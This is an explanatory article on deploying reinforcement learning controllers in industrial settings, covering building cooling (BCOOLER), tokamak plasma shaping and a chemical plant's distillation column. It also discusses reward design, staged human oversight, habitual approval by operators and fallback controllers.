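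But a plant that is switched off uses no energy, so it would earn the highest possible reward. The designer has to add everything else the owner wants as further terms or limits, and several things make that hard:

- **Wear.** Scale, dirt and corrosion make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. The same settings can therefore use different amounts of energy in spring and autumn.
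- **Rare faults.** The logs of a well-run plant contain few breakdowns to learn from.
- **Late results.** If a laboratory test of the product takes hours, the plant may make hours' worth of bad product before anyone knows.
- **Unwritten rules.** Operators can recognise a bad situation more easily than they can list every possible one.

### The established method: model predictive control

Engineers already have a method for balancing several measurements at once, called model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of settings over a fixed period, such as the next hour. It chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost that stays within the limits, applies only the first setting, reads the sensors and calculates again. For the hospital's cooling plant, the cost might be

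cost = sum over the next hour of [price × energy + w × (water temperature − target)²]

Somebody has to choose the weight w, just as in a reward, but the two methods use their formulas differently:

| | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| When the controller needs the formula | At every step of operation | Usually only in training |
| What it needs to know about the plant | A model quick enough to optimise on the spot | A simulator, which can be slow, or data from the plant |
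| Form of the formula | Usually smooth and simple | Any number a computer can calculate |
| If the price of electricity changes | The next calculation uses the new price | The policy needs the price as an input, or more training |

Tracey, Michi and colleagues point out in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) that a reward used only in training can include quantities that are hard to measure on the real machine.

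The main argument against MPC, made in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022; not the HIL-SERL team), is that engineers must build, check and maintain a detailed physical model for each building. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) adds that advanced process control, the family of methods that includes MPC, copes badly with rapid vaporisation and with major changes in raw materials or machinery. Both arguments come from developers of reinforcement learning systems, and neither team published a direct comparison with MPC.

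### Three systems on real equipment

Luo and colleagues controlled the cooling of buildings, and Yokogawa controlled part of a chemical plant. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) controlled an experimental fusion machine.

| | Cooling plants | Fusion machine | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or objective | Minus the energy used in five minutes | A mixture of errors in the plasma's shape, position and current | Steady liquid level, good product, less steam; no published formula |
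| Limits outside the reward | 59 on settings, 24 on sensor readings | Training runs ended at operating limits, with no guarantee on the machine | Existing interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Who or what could take over | Operators, the developers, or an automatic switch to the old controller | Nobody could react in time; the team advises a fallback controller for machines that disruptions could damage | Operators, by returning to the normal control system |
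| Length of run | Three months at each site, on alternate days | About one second per experiment | 35 days, then routine use |
| Result | 9% and 13% less energy | Average shape error of 0.75 cm in the main test | Product fit to ship; 40% less steam |
| Compared with | A rule-based controller, retuned for the test | The team's own target of 2 cm | No stated baseline for the steam |
| What the real equipment revealed | Limits that conflicted with each other | Power supplies that could stick | Operators uneasy about unfamiliar valve movements |

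### Cooling two buildings

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane Technologies, tested a system called BCOOLER. One site was a university campus and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each had a plant of chillers, pumps and cooling towers, which Trane's existing controller ran by fixed rules. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose new settings in four steps:

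1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that satisfied all 59 limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 sensor readings that would follow from each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded combinations likely to break a limit on a sensor reading, with a wider safety margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. Five per cent of the time it tried a promising combination whose effects were less certain.

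This is close to model predictive control with a learned model. Because the system compares its predictions with the limits at every step, engineers can change a limit without retraining the networks.

The team considered adding penalties to the reward for breaking limits, but found it very hard to get people to name specific values. The limits were also complicated. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the building's manager.

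#### Where the savings came from

Part of the saving came from a trade-off between the chillers and the cooling towers. If the tower fans work harder, they send colder water to the chiller, which then needs less power. With invented figures for one afternoon:

| Water from the tower | Tower fans | Chiller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 10 kW | 200 kW | 210 kW |
| 26 °C | 18 kW | 186 kW | 204 kW |
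| 24 °C | 36 kW | 176 kW | 212 kW |

The best water temperature changes with the weather and the demand for cooling. The old controller used a fixed temperature setting, whereas BCOOLER adjusted it and set it lower on average.

BCOOLER also learned to allow for a badly calibrated sensor. The limit was a reading of 45 °F (about 7 °C) on the sensor in the shared supply pipe. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so setting that chiller to 45 °F produced a supply reading of 43 °F. BCOOLER set it to 47 °F instead. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the supply sensor is accurate. If the supply sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same training would have sent out water at 47 °F while the sensor still showed 45 °F.

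#### What the logs couldn't teach

The old controller had produced months of data, but its fixed rules rarely varied some settings. Networks trained on this data learned to predict energy use from the weather and the demand, often without using the settings. Their predictions matched the logged data well but were useless for choosing between settings.

The team therefore trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although there was about ten times as much from the old controller. They also wrote tests based on what cooling engineers know. For example, running a second chiller should increase energy use when the demand for cooling is about 700 kW but reduce it at about 2,800 kW. Performance on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into service.

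Other problems appeared only in operation. Sometimes BCOOLER found no setting that satisfied every limit, and engineers had to work out with Trane which limits conflicted. At other times the old controller chose settings that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, which showed that some limits were stricter than necessary. The building managers had never had to write their rules this precisely.

The team also used hand-written rules, rather than the learner, to choose how many chillers to run. Chillers weren't supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding to stop one required a forecast far beyond the networks' 15 minutes.

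#### How solid the savings are

BCOOLER and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. Alternating days is much better than comparing one season with the next, because a newly cleaned chiller benefits both controllers.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 13% saving was at the mixed-use complex and the 9% at the university. Both tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. A plant that uses most of its energy in summer might therefore save less over a full year. But Trane had tuned the old controller before the test, so savings could be larger at an ordinary plant whose controller hasn't been tuned.

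The claim that occupants stayed comfortable is based on BCOOLER breaking the managers' limits about as rarely as the old controller did. Those limits are a proxy for comfort, as a comfort index such as PMV would be.

The algorithm came from earlier work on Google's data centres, where demand is steadier and the controller had fewer settings to choose. The economics survey doesn't count that work as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. The survey describes the evidence from the two buildings as coming from field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

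### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate power from nuclear fusion. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne has 19 control coils, and its controller sets their voltages 10,000 times a second.

Conventional control uses separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and engineers have to redo much of the design for each new shape. Degrave and colleagues instead trained a single neural network in a simulator and used the reward to specify the plasma they wanted. To hold two separate plasmas in the chamber at once, they changed the starting conditions and wrote a new reward. The network kept both stable for the full 0.2-second experiment.

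A reward can also deliberately leave some outcomes unspecified. When the team rewarded only a certain plasma position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma, which is naturally more stable. Omitting the shape was harmless because the team had no preference about it in that test.

#### How strict should the reward be?

The reward converts each error, such as the distance between the actual and desired edge of the plasma, into a quality score from 0 to 1. In Tracey and colleagues' version, the score is

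quality = 2 / (1 + 19ᶻ), where z = (error − good) / (bad − good)

with a maximum of 1. An error at the "good" value gets full marks, and one at the "bad" value gets 0.1. The original reward set these values at 0.5 cm and 5 cm. Tracey and colleagues tried a stricter one with 0 and 2.5 cm:

| Error | Original reward | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
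| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The original reward gives no reason to reduce the error below 0.5 cm. The stricter reward does, but it gives a beginner almost no credit for reducing an error from 10 cm to 5 cm.

In simulation, the stricter reward reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm when the plasma only had to keep its starting shape. But it failed on a harder task, a "snowflake" shape that requires the controller to bring two points of zero magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section close together. Policies trained on the stricter reward from the beginning had an average shape error of 4.5 cm on this task, compared with 1.1 cm for the original reward.

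The formula for combining the scores made this worse because it is a weighted average that gives the lowest score the most weight. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.6, but if the lower score is heavily weighted, the result is about 0.33. Improving the higher score then hardly affects the reward, much as one fault can mask another in temporal logic.

Training first on the original reward and then on the stricter one solved the problem. The average error in the positions of the two points fell to 0.29 cm, compared with 0.54 cm after the same amount of extra training on the original reward.

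#### From the simulator to the machine

Not all the improvements carried over to the real machine. On the simple task, the stricter reward cut the error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 cm, but on TCV the error rose from 0.70 to 0.86 cm. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training. Each figure comes from a single experiment, so chance may also have contributed.

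For the snowflake, the average error in the positions of the two points was 1.74 cm on TCV, down from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. The training software had also improved, so the decrease can't all be attributed to the reward. But the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, and 0.58 seconds after the network took over, the controller lost the plasma, an event known as a disruption. The average covers only the period before the disruption.

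Degrave and colleagues also had to deal with a fault in the power supplies, which could stick at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. They added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero, and the network learned to use higher voltages to cross zero quickly.

Later papers cover other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to high-performance experiments on the DIII-D tokamak, with training in a simulator. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) both deal with EXL-50U.

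### Two valves at a chemical plant

The evidence on the chemical plant comes mostly from statements by Yokogawa, which sells the system, and by its customer. The chemical company JSR owned the plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, during the first test, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures.

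Two valves affect the column's liquid level and how much of its heat comes from waste heat instead of fresh steam. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air. Staff say they had tried to automate the valves with conventional and advanced process control but failed, so operators set them by hand.

Zhao and Campos's goal language distinguishes between "reach", which means getting into a target range, and "drive", which means getting there and staying there as much as possible. "Drive" fits a column like this because the task has no end point, and the controller has to keep the level within 5% of its target day after day.

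In January and February 2022, Yokogawa's algorithm controlled the valves for 35 days. According to the companies, all the product met its specification and staff had to do little more than monitor the system. In their 2022 statement, the companies also claimed energy savings but gave no figure. A later company page, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports a 40% reduction in steam use without giving the period or the baseline, so better weather or more waste heat could explain part of the reduction.

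An improved version took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had officially adopted the system. The later, undated page describes it as still in routine use. Staff hoped to narrow the range from 5% to about 2%.

According to the same page, several operators phoned a manager during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Even when a plant has a working stop button, operators may not be sure they are allowed to press it.

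### From advice to autonomous control

Yokogawa trained its controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data, then checked its decisions against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next, experienced operators judged its suggestions on live data and typed the suggested settings into the control system themselves. The controller moved the valves directly only after these steps.

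Other plants could follow a similar sequence:

| Stage | Who changes the settings | Evidence needed before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator, who accepts or rejects each suggestion | Sensible decisions in a simulator and on past records |
| Supervised control | The controller, within narrow limits, while an operator watches | Good suggestions on live data, reasons for the rejected ones, and tests with sensor errors and worn equipment |
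| Autonomous control with fallback | The controller, with the old one ready to take over | A fair comparison across seasons and operating conditions, and successful practice handovers |

#### When operators approve by habit

The advice stage protects the plant only if operators check the suggestions. A system that makes a suggestion every five minutes produces 288 a day, and checking each for a minute would take 4.8 hours. If nearly all are good, an operator may soon start approving them without checking them.

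The approval rate won't show whether operators are checking the suggestions. Suppose 4 of the 2,016 suggestions in a week are bad. An attentive operator who rejects three of them approves 99.85% of suggestions, while one who never looks approves 100%. A manager could easily take the 100% as stronger evidence for moving to the next stage.

The plant also loses information, because a rejection with a reason, such as "that pump vibrates at low flow", can reveal a rule that nobody had written down. If the learner treats approvals as human feedback, it may learn that the bad suggestions were good. Operators who stop thinking about the settings may also become less able to take over.

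A better test is to mix in some deliberately bad suggestions that the system will never carry out. Out of 20 of these, the attentive operator should reject about 15 and the other should reject none. The plant could also ask operators about only large or unusual changes, so that they have fewer decisions to make, or sometimes ask them to write down their own setting before they see the suggestion. Yokogawa's statements don't include the number of suggestions that operators rejected.

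#### Letting the controller act

Before the controller acts directly on the plant, engineers should find out how much the plant can differ from the simulator without causing a failure. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates this search. In one example, a simulated car has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The program changes how strongly the car responds to steering and acceleration, then looks for a run in which the trained controller breaks one of these limits. It tries to find the smallest change that causes a failure, since small changes are more likely in practice.

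For a cooling plant, the same kind of search could show how far a temperature sensor can drift before the water gets too warm. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated systems. Also, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

Direct control also lets people measure the controller's own performance. When operators filter its suggestions, the results reflect their judgement as well as the controller's. BCOOLER's trial measured what the controller achieved on the alternate days when it was in charge. Operators had to turn a switch to let it start, and Trane had to turn the switch again after any interruption.

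#### Relying on the fallback

Autonomous control needs a longer record. If serious problems occur at random but at a constant rate, 35 days without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once every 12 days on average. A year without one would lower that limit to about once every four months, and would include both summer and winter. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the networks are retrained, and Luo and colleagues updated BCOOLER's every day, so the tests for new models matter as much as the record.

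The old controller must also be able to recover from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. If BCOOLER shuts down a chiller just before a hot afternoon and then hands back control, the two-hour rule may delay the restart. Engineers should therefore practise handovers at difficult times as well as when cooling demand is low.

On TCV, the first two stages are impossible. In one of Degrave and colleagues' experiments, a small vertical movement of the plasma could grow almost threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps, which is too fast for an operator to approve anything. Beforehand, people have to set the targets, check the policy in simulation and decide whether the machine can survive a disruption. If it can't, Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock that protects the machine automatically.
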